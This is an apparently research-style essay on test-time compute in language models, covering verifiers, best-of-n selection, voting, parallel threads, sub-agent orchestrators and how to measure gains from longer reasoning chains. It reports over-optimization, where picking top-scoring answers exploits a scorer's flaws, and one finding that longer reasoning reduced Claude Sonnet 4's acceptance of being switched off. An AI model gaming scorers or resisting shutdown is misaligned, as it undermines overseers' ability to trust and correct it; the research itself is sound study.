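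According to the success formula, extra samples never lower accuracy on a given problem. They can still do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as with a program that contains a hidden bug. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to each correct program, 0 to each failure to find a passing program, and a penalty to each false positive. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. They conclude that the best number is often below ten, though it was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models when the penalty was small.

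A simplified model in the same paper shows why later attempts are riskier, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Llama has an 87% chance of success per attempt on the 58% of tasks that are easy, and a 13% chance on the 42% that are hard. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore correct 84% of the time. If the first program fails, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and a program that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. After many failures, the figure approaches 37%. It falls because most of the tasks still unsolved are hard, even though Llama and the tests stay the same.

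### Adding more judges

When no tests are available, one option is to ask several language models to judge each candidate and follow the majority. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a large enough panel would almost always be right if the judges made independent mistakes and each was right more than half the time. In practice, an answer that misleads one judge often misleads the others. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers misled at least six of the judges.

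Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the true and false acceptance rates when a majority of $k$ judgements decides. The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of the two, so $k$ judgements lower the ceiling, relative to a single one, exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

In other words, extra judges hurt when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong answers are convincing enough to win over a judge 75% of the time, while the other 40% do so only 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of all wrong answers. A very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts every convincing one. All judges accept the same 90% of correct answers, so a panel does no better on these than a single judge. If the model is right 40% of the time, moving from one judge to a large panel lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

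The measured effect on MATH-500 was much smaller. Going from one judgement to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling and the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, nine judgements reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate with 64 candidates by 4.8 points.

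Using a second model to generate answers runs into a similar problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems. Iyengar calculated that mixing their answers would have added five points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6.

Iyengar proposes SPLIT, which estimates these error rates and correlations from a small set of labelled examples, then decides how many samples to draw, which models to use and how much verification to do. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

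### Picking the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a yes or no. In best-of-*n* sampling, a program draws $n$ candidates and submits the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a standard formula for its accuracy:

$$V_n=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

Here $u$ is a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $Q(u)$ is the share of candidates at that rank that are correct. The factor $nu^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's rank. As $n$ grows, the winner's rank moves toward 1. With 64 samples, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. With enough samples, only the accuracy of the highest-scoring candidates matters.

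Suppose a scorer ranks correct answers above wrong ones, except for one kind of wrong answer that appears once in 1,000 samples and gets the highest scores of all. If the model is right 10% of the time, picking the top-scoring answer raises accuracy to 65% with ten samples and 90% with 100. Accuracy then falls to 37% with 1,000 samples, because 63% of sets that size contain at least one of these high-scoring wrong answers, and it is close to zero with 10,000. Yet the scorer would correctly rank about 99.9% of pairs containing one correct and one wrong answer.

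This is called over-optimization, or reward hacking. Picking the highest-scoring answer from enough random ones will turn up an answer that exploits the scorer's flaw, even if the model isn't trying to exploit it.

The flaw does not have to be so unusual. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-*n* as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have bell-shaped score distributions. Correct answers have the higher average ($\mu_c>\mu_w$), but the scores of wrong answers vary more ($\sigma_w>\sigma_c$). With a few samples, the higher average gives correct answers the advantage. With many samples, the wider distribution produces the highest scores, and accuracy tends to zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct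 one at roughly

$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this is about 7 samples. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. A modest difference between two scorers can therefore determine whether a user ever sees the decline.

Gui and colleagues ask more generally which scoring errors cause a decline. If a score is an answer's true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, more samples never hurt. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict, the highest scores eventually reflect mostly noise, and best-of-*n* does no better than picking at random. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, it can do worse than random.

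Experiments have found over-optimization, but their results differ on how common it is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as $n$ increases. Faria and Smith say in *Sample, Don't Search* that search methods guided by reward models often get worse with more computation. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly finds that with more candidates, the selected action is increasingly likely to be one whose score is too high.

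Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared best-of-*n*, which picks the highest-scoring answer, with majority voting on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They drew 32 answers per problem from a model with 32 billion parameters and scored them with a much smaller verifier. A single sample was right 51.9% of the time, the highest-scoring answer 60.8%, and the majority answer 66.6%. With more samples, the accuracy of best-of-*n* levelled off and sometimes declined. The best results came from combining scores and votes. One such method, which adds up the scores of matching answers and picks the answer with the highest total, was right 68.8% of the time. A single wrong answer with a very high score has less influence under this method, because its score is compared with the combined score of many matching answers.

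Gui and colleagues found fewer failures. In existing collections of answers to questions from several fields, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. These collections had only 32 answers per question, so a flaw confined to the top 1% of scores would mostly not show up in them. Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled test with 256 answers per problem from MATH-500 and GSM8K. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When the question was withheld, one model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at four samples and was six points lower at 256. Gui and colleagues warn against assuming that a rising curve will continue beyond the largest pool tested.

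The same scorer can also do well on one task and poorly on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, a system that combines the outputs of several verifiers into one score. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for the language-model judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single judge.

Several methods reduce over-optimization by relying less on the single highest score. Choosing at random while favoring higher-scoring candidates helped only modestly in the robotics experiments. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a variant of best-of-*n* that provably eliminates reward hacking when quality is measured by how often an answer wins a pairwise comparison. Yano and colleagues estimate the score distributions of correct and wrong answers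 from the scores alone, without labelled answers, and stop sampling before a wrong answer is likely to score highest. Their method assumes that the group with the higher average score is the correct one.

### Proof checkers

In formal mathematics, every step of a proof is written in a precise language that a program can check. If the checker accepts a proof, the proof is valid. The false acceptance rate is therefore zero, the precision ceiling is 100%, and the success formula becomes

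$$S_N=1-(1-\tau p)^N$$

This is the coverage formula with a smaller $p$, because the checker rejects some correct proofs, for instance when checking them takes too long. Suppose the model finds a correct proof 1% of the time and the checker accepts only half of the correct proofs. With 1,000 samples, the success rate is still 99.3%. The verifier in the table accepted 90% of correct answers, but the success rate with it on an equally hard problem never rose above about 15%.

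A proof checker can't guarantee that the formal statement matches the user's intended question. If someone translates the question incorrectly, the model may produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, and drawing more samples won't correct the translation. Stroebl and colleagues point out that most fields have no verifier as reliable as a proof checker. Good test suites can be nearly as reliable on some problems. When Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests, a competitive-programming benchmark, the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few.

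## Whether gains from parallel sampling belong to the model

The verifier limits what selection can deliver, and in most setups it isn't part of the model. Anyone who reads a parallel gain as a sign of search inside the model may therefore be crediting the model with the selector's work. The argument against that reading runs as follows:

1. Given the prompt, the samples are independent of one another.
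2. No run compares one sample with another.
3. A selector outside the runs makes the choice.
4. So the gain is no evidence that any run contains search.

A server may process several samples at once, but the text of one never enters the input of another. The samples can still resemble one another because the same weights produce them all. If the model misreads a problem, every sample may fail in the same way without any information passing between them.

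Each run has access only to its own text, so the model can't compare its answer with those from other runs. In the Countdown example, the checking code rejected the three wrong expressions, and it would have rejected them if a person had typed them.

The earlier point about coverage also applies when an accept-or-reject verifier selects the answer. If two models have the same single-sample success rate and the verifier accepts their answers at the same rates, they gain equally from parallel sampling, even if only one of them searches.

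A gain from parallel sampling isn't evidence against search within each sample either. If a chess model writes out a search tree before each move, a vote over ten samples might well be more accurate than a single sample, even though every sample contains a search. To find out whether a sample contains search, one has to study the sample itself.

### One pool of programs, several scores

The best evidence for the selector's role comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* Their benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 errands in simulated apps and 30 jobs on a computer's command line. They tested five inexpensive models under up to four protocols. On mathematics and programming, these work as follows:

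- **Direct:** the model answers once.
- **Parallel@2:** the model answers twice, and a simple rule keeps one answer. For programs, the rule keeps the one that passes more of the public examples, which are sample inputs and outputs that come with the problem.
- **Parallel@4:** the model answers three times, then reads all three answers and names the best.
- **Revise@4:** the model answers, criticizes its answer and revises it if the critique finds a fault.

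The number in each name is the cap on total output, as a multiple of Direct's allowance.

In programming, Parallel@4 used more computation than Parallel@2 but did worse. Compared with Direct, Parallel@2 gained 31 problems across the five models and lost none, while Parallel@4 gained 18 and lost 61, which lowered average accuracy by 8.6 points.

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues separated coverage from conversion, which is the share of pools containing a correct answer that end in a correct submission. They then applied other selection rules to the programs saved from Parallel@4. The programs stayed the same, so any change in the score had to come from the selection rule. The maximum score is 500, since five models each attempted 100 problems.

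| Rule applied to the saved programs | Correct submissions |
|---|---|
| The model judges; no submission if judging fails | 376 |
| The model judges; first non-empty program if judging fails | 437 |
| Most public examples passed | 453 |
| Pools with a correct program (coverage) | 457 |

Direct scored 419, so the same programs score 43 submissions lower than Direct under the first rule and 34 higher under the third. The third rule also costs 12–49% less, depending on the model, because it needs no judging calls.

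Most of the difference between the first rule and the third has little to do with judgement. In 359 pools every recorded program was correct, yet the first rule produced only 315 correct submissions from them. In the other 44, judging returned no valid choice and the software submitted nothing. The second rule, which keeps the first non-empty program when judging fails, recovered 61 correct submissions across all the pools. The remaining 16 of the 77 submissions gained by the third rule came from better choices in the 98 pools that held both correct and incorrect programs. The first rule solved 61 of these 98, the second 78 and the third 94.

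The mathematics replay gave a much smaller difference. Of 292 complete pools, 209 contained a correct answer. Selecting by the model's own judgement gave 185 correct answers, or 186 with the same fallback, and majority voting gave 182. The uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero. A selector with strong outside evidence, such as test results, can pick a correct answer from nearly every pool that contains one. In mathematics neither selector had such evidence, and each missed the correct answer in more than 20 of the 209 pools.

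The replays are limited because Yang and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and protocol only once and devised some of the choice rules after seeing the first results. But a gap of 15 points between two rules on identical programs is too large to dismiss, and it directly supports the premise that the selector makes the choice. The replays don't show how any model wrote its programs. Even under Direct, a model could run a program on the public examples before submitting it, so a single attempt may already have included some trying and checking.

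Yang and colleagues attribute each success rate to the whole configuration, which includes the model, the protocol, the available information and the software around the model. They deny that the rate is an intrinsic property of the model.

Revise@4 is different because the model evaluates an answer and can then change it. If $p$ is the accuracy of the initial answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and $d$ the share of correct answers that it loses, accuracy changes by

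$$\Delta=(1-p)r-pd$$

At 80% accuracy, revision helps only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it loses correct ones. Two of the models had enough room for this protocol. In 320 attempts at mathematics and programming problems, revision recovered two submissions and lost two. One recovery replaced an empty answer, and one loss occurred because the critique ran out of tokens and the software discarded a correct program. The model itself therefore repaired one wrong answer and spoiled one correct one.

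Selection among finished attempts is also impossible when attempts have lasting effects. An agent can't always undo a change it makes in an app, so on the app and command-line tasks the model drafted several plans and carried out only the one it picked. On the app tasks, this lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points with two plans and 4.6 with four. The drop doesn't show that comparing plans is useless, because some models rarely got to the point of carrying out a plan. MiniMax M2.5, for example, failed during planning or selection in 159 of 160 tasks.

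### Who generates, evaluates and chooses

The argument fits sampling with a test suite perfectly. Other methods give the model a larger part in the work.

| Method | Generates | Evaluates | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples with a test suite | Model | Test suite | Program |
| Majority vote | Model | No one; a program counts matches | Program |
| Model judges its own samples | Model | Model, in another run | Model, in that other run |
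| Tree search | Model, from partial answers the program kept | Often the model, in separate calls | Program |
| Trained parallel threads | Model, in child threads | Child and parent threads | Parent thread |
| Agent that starts copies | Copies | Agent, sometimes with tests | Agent |

A majority vote uses only the model's own answers, so the whole gain belongs to the model in the sense that all the information comes from it. If a vote is right more often than a single sample, the model must have favored the correct answer on many of the problems where single samples sometimes failed. But no run had access to the tally. A faulty calculator that gives the right sum 60% of the time, and otherwise always the same wrong one, would be right about 75% of the time in a vote of 11 and 98% in a vote of 101. This improvement would not show that the calculator weighs one sum against another, only that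 its errors are random enough for counting to remove them.

Developers' descriptions can blur the difference between a model and a single run of it. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports a score of 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using computation equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model. The post adds that "Claude can have multiple different extended thought processes simultaneously". This is true if "Claude" means the weights, which many runs can share, but not if it means a single run, because Anthropic's researchers sampled the thought processes independently and used a vote, a second copy of Claude or a scoring model to choose among them.

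When a model reads its own samples and picks the best, the judging run compares candidates, so the second premise fails for that run. But the judging run did not generate the candidates, and the runs that generated them did not compare them. A program arranges these runs into a search, which counts as external because the choice is made outside the runs that produced the answers.

A gain from self-judging is still more informative about the model than a gain from a test suite. It shows that the model can tell some correct answers from wrong ones when they are side by side, which a useful internal search would also require. The SELF-POT mathematics results give little evidence of this ability, because self-judging did about as well as voting. Qwen3-Next had a correct answer in 38 of its 60 pools but picked it in only 30, one fewer than voting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash picked a correct answer in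 52, two more than voting.

In *CodeMonkeys*, a system for repairing software, the model writes a test script alongside each draft repair and revises both as it runs them. The system then narrows the pool by counting how many of the model's tests each repair passes, and uses a final run to choose among the remaining repairs. It resolved 57.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The model supplies most of the judgement, but executing the tests provides facts that the model could have got wrong. The accuracy of the whole system doesn't show how much each contributed.

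The independence premise also fails in tree search, because the program decides which partial answers to keep and the model's next proposals build on those. This can be far more efficient than sampling complete answers. Suppose that only one of the 1,152 paths in four-number Countdown reached the target. Randomly guessing complete paths would take 1,152 tries on average. If an evaluator could always recognize the right move, a program could find the path in at most 40 checks by checking the 24 first moves, keeping the right one, and doing the same with the 12 second moves and 4 third moves.

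The efficiency comes from evaluating partial answers. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski calls a simple filter a weak optimizer because it has only one iteration. Best-of-*n* is such a filter, whereas tree search filters at each step. If the model's ratings were no better than chance, the program would keep random candidates and most of the advantage would disappear. A gain from tree search is therefore evidence that the model rates partial answers well, but not that it would generate, rate and discard them in a single run without the program.

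In one experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), one model develops solutions and a different model chooses among them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as the orchestrator, the model that directs the others, but it may only pick which existing solution to develop next and can't offer ideas or write instructions. Copies of MiniMax-M2.5 develop the solutions. The combined system searches, but no run of either model contains the whole process. MiniMax-M2.5 struggled when it had to pick solutions itself, so skill at producing solutions evidently doesn't guarantee skill at choosing among them.

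### Threads that run in parallel and merge

Several companies sell reasoning modes that run many lines of thought in parallel. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a mode that generates and considers many ideas at once, and can revise or combine them before settling on an answer. Google says it used reinforcement learning to encourage the model to use these reasoning paths. According to TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025), Jack Rae of Google DeepMind spoke of parallel chains of thought "that can integrate with each other". If the chains exchange information before they finish, they aren't independent samples, and the attribution argument doesn't apply to them as it stands.

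Later products are described similarly. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits Deep Think's benchmark scores to exploring several hypotheses at once. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents a "Contemplating mode" in which several agents reason in parallel, and contrasts it with letting one agent think for longer. *Life After Llama* adds that these agents propose solutions, refine them and aggregate the results.

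The announcements from Google and Meta don't specify what merges the parallel threads. It could be a vote, a fixed program, a separate scoring model or a run of the main model that reads all the threads. These would support quite different conclusions about the model, so we can't tell from the reported scores whether the model itself compares alternatives.

*ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes a model that can write two special commands in addition to ordinary text. "Spawn" starts one or more child threads, and "join" ends them. Until the join, the children are as isolated as ordinary samples, because none can read another's text. A component called a reducer then combines their outputs, for instance by placing them one after another or by summarizing them. The parent thread continues from the result, so it can compare what the children found.

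The word "parallel" doesn't always imply this isolation. *Parallel-R1* (2025) trains models to reason in parallel under two designs. One changes the network's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier text, so that text in one path can't draw on text in another. The other leaves the network unchanged, so later paths can draw on earlier ones, and what look like alternatives may be successive steps in one line of reasoning.

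Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, tested spawning and joining on Countdown with a small model trained from scratch. A conventional solver generated 500,000 demonstrations in which a parent thread hands parts of the search to child threads. Each child sees only the text that the parent passes to it, and returns a solution if it finds one, but not its failed attempts. The parent then continues from its own earlier text and what the children returned.

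Pan and colleagues also trained a model to write the whole search in one chain and drew independent samples from it. With eight samples, its coverage was 68.4%, while the threaded model solved 80.1% of the puzzles with a similar total number of tokens. Even a perfect selector couldn't have got more than 68.4% from those eight samples, so better selection can't explain the difference. The context limit explains part of it, because one chain had to fit within 4,096 tokens, whereas the threaded model could spread its work over several windows of that size. The two models also learned from different demonstrations.

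Reinforcement learning then raised the threaded model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, while the average number of child threads rose from 6.1 to 8.2. To test whether the model had learned to search better or only to search more, Pan and colleagues made it use ten child threads before and after this training. Accuracy was 83.2% before and 83.3% after, so nearly all the improvement came from using more computation.

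In this case the model generates the candidates, tests them and continues from the successful ones. A program runs the threads but contributes no judgement, much like the program that feeds each new token back into the network. If the parent and its children count as one run, this is internal search. The solver's demonstrations and the written threads are the evidence for this, and the rise in accuracy would not have established it.

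### Agents that start copies of themselves

Some agents decide when to start others. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator plans the task, creates sub-agents while it works, coordinates them and combines their results. The sub-agents may have different tools, instructions and even underlying models.

Moonshot AI announced *Kimi K2.5* as a model trained to be an orchestrator, directing up to 100 sub-agents without predefined roles or workflows. The sub-agents stay fixed during this training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other publicly documented industrial system whose developer explicitly reports training the orchestrator this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can also delegate to sub-agents, but the survey treats this as a feature of the surrounding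 software, not evidence of such training.

An orchestrator that starts several copies is searching only if they produce alternatives and it chooses among them. If it sends 50 sub-agents to look up the revenue of 50 companies, it is just dividing up the work. If it sends three copies to fix the same bug, tests the three repairs and keeps the best, it is searching. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes splitting complex tasks into different sub-problems, which is closer to the first example. A swarm's higher score therefore can't show that the orchestrator compares options. The orchestrator's transcript might show this, if it records several attempts at the same sub-problem and a choice that depends on their results.

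When the orchestrator and its copies are the same model, and the orchestrator chooses among the candidates, the case for crediting the model is about as strong as it is with trained threads. If other models generate the candidates or a fixed program picks the winner, only part of the credit belongs to the model.

### When the system searches and the model does not

A good reply to the attribution argument is that people use systems, and a model inside a sampling loop is part of a system that searches. This is consistent with the argument. A chess program searches even if the network inside it only scores one position at a time. Similarly, if a language model has no internal search, it doesn't follow that a product built around it is a mere tool.

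Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. A test with a single attempt would probably miss it, but a loop that makes 10,000 attempts and keeps the answers that meet a harmful criterion will almost certainly find one. Anyone assessing the product therefore has to test the model together with its loop.

It also matters where the criterion is. If the selector is a test suite, engineers can read, change or remove it, which answers part of the worry about criteria that no one has inspected. A learned scoring model brings some of that worry back, because its criterion is also hidden in weights. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* observed that a system can search internally and still fail to optimize anything in its environment if its picture of the world is wrong. An external loop with a bad verifier can fail in a similar way.

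But as the route-finder example showed, search alone doesn't make a system a dangerous agent. Whether a sampling loop can act on the world depends on what it's connected to, and its goals depend on the selector as well as the model.

The system's search is the wrong evidence for what training put into the weights, because it disappears when someone removes the sampling loop. Any search inside the model stays with it wherever it is copied. This separation is less clear when models are trained to run the loop themselves. An orchestrator that has learned when to start copies and how to use their results could use that skill in any software that lets it start them.

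## Measuring the gain from a longer reasoning chain

The attribution argument doesn't apply to longer reasoning, because one run writes the whole chain and the model itself does any comparing and choosing in it. But the gain from a longer chain is harder to measure than the gain from more samples. A user sets the number of samples, while chain length depends largely on the model, and whatever makes a chain long may also affect whether the answer is right.

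To define the gain exactly, keep the model, the questions and the sampling settings fixed, and let $A(\ell)$ be the average accuracy when an experimenter sets the chain's length to $\ell$ tokens. The sequential gain from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ is

$$G=A(\ell_2)-A(\ell_1),\qquad A(\ell)=P(\text{correct}\mid \mathrm{do}(L=\ell))$$

The "do" means that someone imposes the length. Without it, $P(\text{correct}\mid L=\ell)$ is the accuracy of the answers that happened to have that length, which can be very different. To draw a length curve, researchers sort answers by length, ask the model for more effort, or force the chain to stop early or continue. Sorting doesn't impose a length, so it doesn't measure $G$.

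### Sorting answers by length

When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, it published a plot in which accuracy rose smoothly with test-time compute. Some readers took this as a sign that o1 ran a search algorithm. Nathan Lambert had leaned that way too, but in his 2024 Interconnects post, *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he explained how to draw such a plot without search. One could sample several answers to each question, group them by token count, and plot each group's accuracy against answer length. Lambert was speculating about what OpenAI had done, but his point applies to any curve whose makers don't explain how they varied the length.

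Sorting answers by chain length shows only a correlation, because the difficulty of a question affects both length and accuracy. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, whatever the length of its chain. It writes short chains for 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, and long chains for the rest. The short answers are then right 78% of the time and the long ones 42%, even though length has no effect. If the model instead writes short chains for 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, accuracy rises with length from 42% to 78%.

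Comparing answers to the same question removes this problem. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) finds that shorter chains for the same question are generally more accurate. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters mainly on questions that a model solves some of the time. Accuracy on these questions peaks near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers and falls when chains are shorter or longer than that. On the easiest and hardest questions, accuracy barely changes with length.

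Even within one question, a chain may be long because it contains an error. If the model goes wrong early, it may run into a contradiction and lengthen the chain by trying to repair it, and cutting that chain short would not make its answer right. The first of these two papers also counts failed steps, and their share of the chain tracks accuracy more consistently than length does, which fits this explanation.

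### Asking for more effort

An experimenter can also ask for longer reasoning with a phrase such as "think harder", a token budget in the prompt, or a developer's low, medium and high settings. The experimenter runs every question at every setting, so the questions are equally hard at each point on the curve. However, the curve measures the effect of the request, which can change more than the length of the reasoning. One prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 ended its budget instructions with "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS", which might affect how the model reasons as well as how much.

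In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of chain length in two ways on the same tasks. They drew five answers per question, sorted them by length and computed the accuracy at each rank. They also asked for longer reasoning by combining key phrases with token budgets, which lengthened the chains, though only loosely in proportion to the request.

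Sorting a model's answers by length and asking it for more reasoning can give different results. On simple counting questions with five irrelevant mathematical statements inserted, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Gema and colleagues saw no such fall when they asked R1 for more reasoning. On logic puzzles, too, the declines were stronger and more consistent when answers were sorted by length. Gema and colleagues take this as a sign that models allocate their own reasoning badly, but it could equally be that chains get longer when they go wrong. In the longest chains for the logic puzzles, they observed that models often tested one hypothesis after another, particularly when trying to resolve contradictions.

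### Budget forcing

Budget forcing gives an experimenter more control. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced it with a model of the same name, which they made by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Gemini model. The trained model writes its chain, then a marker that ends the thinking, and then its answer. A program controls the length by interfering with this marker:

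1. The program counts tokens as the model writes.
2. To shorten the chain, it inserts the marker as soon as the count reaches a limit, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers with whatever it has so far.
3. To lengthen the chain, it blocks the marker when the model is about to write it, and adds the word "Wait" instead.
4. The model continues from the text that now ends in "Wait". The program can repeat the third step several times.

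In one example, s1 counts the letter r in "raspberry" and gets 2. After the program blocks the marker and adds "Wait", the model rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

Lengthening the reasoning chain raised s1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is a rise from 15 correct answers to 17. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500. On AIME, accuracy had leveled off by the sixth "Wait", and Muennighoff and colleagues note that blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often can lead to repetitive loops.

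In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) attributes most of the curve to shortening the chain. Wu lowered the length limit for several models, including two that had no training on long chains, and accuracy dropped in every case. Those two models began losing correct answers when the limit was about 100 tokens below what they normally needed. s1 could sometimes lose two thirds of its chain and still answer correctly, which suggests that much of the chain was redundant. Such a curve rises from left to right because the experimenter cut short the chains on the left. It is evidence that interrupting a model's reasoning makes its answers worse, but not that the model can do better than it does without intervention.

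Wu also tested lengthening the reasoning chain on AIME 2024 by adding "Wait". The accuracy of s1 rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, because the model kept switching its answers on the same few problems. Other models mostly repeated themselves. A distilled version of DeepSeek R1 (a smaller model trained on R1's reasoning) kept the same answer about 98% of the time after each "Wait", and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct changed its answers more often and improved from 15.6% to 18.9%.

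Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose chains grew longer and more accurate during reinforcement learning. The model improved on its earlier best, but this isn't a sequential gain as defined above, because training changed the weights as well as the length. To separate the two effects, one would have to vary the length while keeping the weights fixed.

### Where more reasoning lowers accuracy

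Gema and colleagues tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba on tasks designed so that longer reasoning might do harm. Some of the tasks are trivial counting questions whose answer is always 2. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds distracting statements about probability or pieces of Python code, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with no extended reasoning, but as its chains got longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with mathematical distractors and to about 80% with code. When asked to reason more, OpenAI's o3 was stable with mathematical distractors and improved with code.

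Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Showing the model a few examples of other students with their grades largely prevented this. As the researchers asked for longer reasoning on logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 improved at first, got worse, and then recovered.

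Longer reasoning also changed answers to questions with no correct answer. On questions about being switched off, the share of responses that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, so their results show that such tasks exist but don't show that they are common. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as the chains got longer.

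In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell sharply when they forced chains to continue far past their normal length. They used three distilled DeepSeek R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest one solved 82.2% of the problems with its normal chains, which averaged 385 tokens. Adding "Wait" to extend the chains raised this to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but accuracy had fallen to 70.3% by 15,980 tokens, about 40 times the normal length. The results may therefore be weak evidence about a larger model that can stop when it has finished.

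These numbers also show why a single slope is a poor summary. Muennighoff and colleagues score a method by its average slope over every pair of points on the curve:

$$\text{Scaling}=\frac{1}{\binom{|\mathcal A|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}$$

Here $f(a)$ is the accuracy at an average length of $a$ tokens, and $\mathcal A$ is the set of lengths tested. For the three GSM8K points, the slopes are +7.1, −0.8 and −1.1 percentage points per 1,000 tokens. Their average is +1.7, even though accuracy ends 12 points below where it started, because the early rise occurs over a short range of lengths and is therefore steep. A sequential gain can't be interpreted without the two lengths it compares.

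### Is the early gain an illusion?

Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the initial rise is an illusion. In their view, extra thinking spreads the model's answers more widely, and some of them land on the correct one by chance. They illustrate this with a model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the reward is another bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, whose center is a distance $d$ away. If $v$ stands for $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_r^2$, the expected reward is

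$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}$$

If the answers are centered far from the reward, spreading them out at first puts more of them near it, but spreading them too far leaves fewer there. The expected reward peaks when $v=d^2$. For example, with $d=3$ and $\sigma_r=1$, it rises from 0.030 to 0.081 as the standard deviation of the answers goes from 1 to 2.8, then drops to 0.038 at 10. The center of the answers never moves, so the model hasn't become any better at the task.

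As evidence, the study measured the entropy of several answers sampled after each "Wait". Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they diverge. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points. As entropy climbed further to 3.0, accuracy fell to 78.3%, about 5 points below its level with normal chains.

The variance explanation is plausible for the decline but less convincing for the rise, because a near miss gets partial reward in the bell-curve model but none on GSM8K. The smallest model was wrong 17.8% of the time before the rise. To gain 5.1 points, it had to turn more than a quarter of those wrong answers into exactly the right number, even if it lost no correct ones. Random variation would rarely do that unless the right number was already a close second choice. Raising the sampling temperature until normal chains give answers as varied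 as those with "Wait" would test the explanation more directly. If accuracy rose by as much as it does with "Wait", the explanation would be much stronger.

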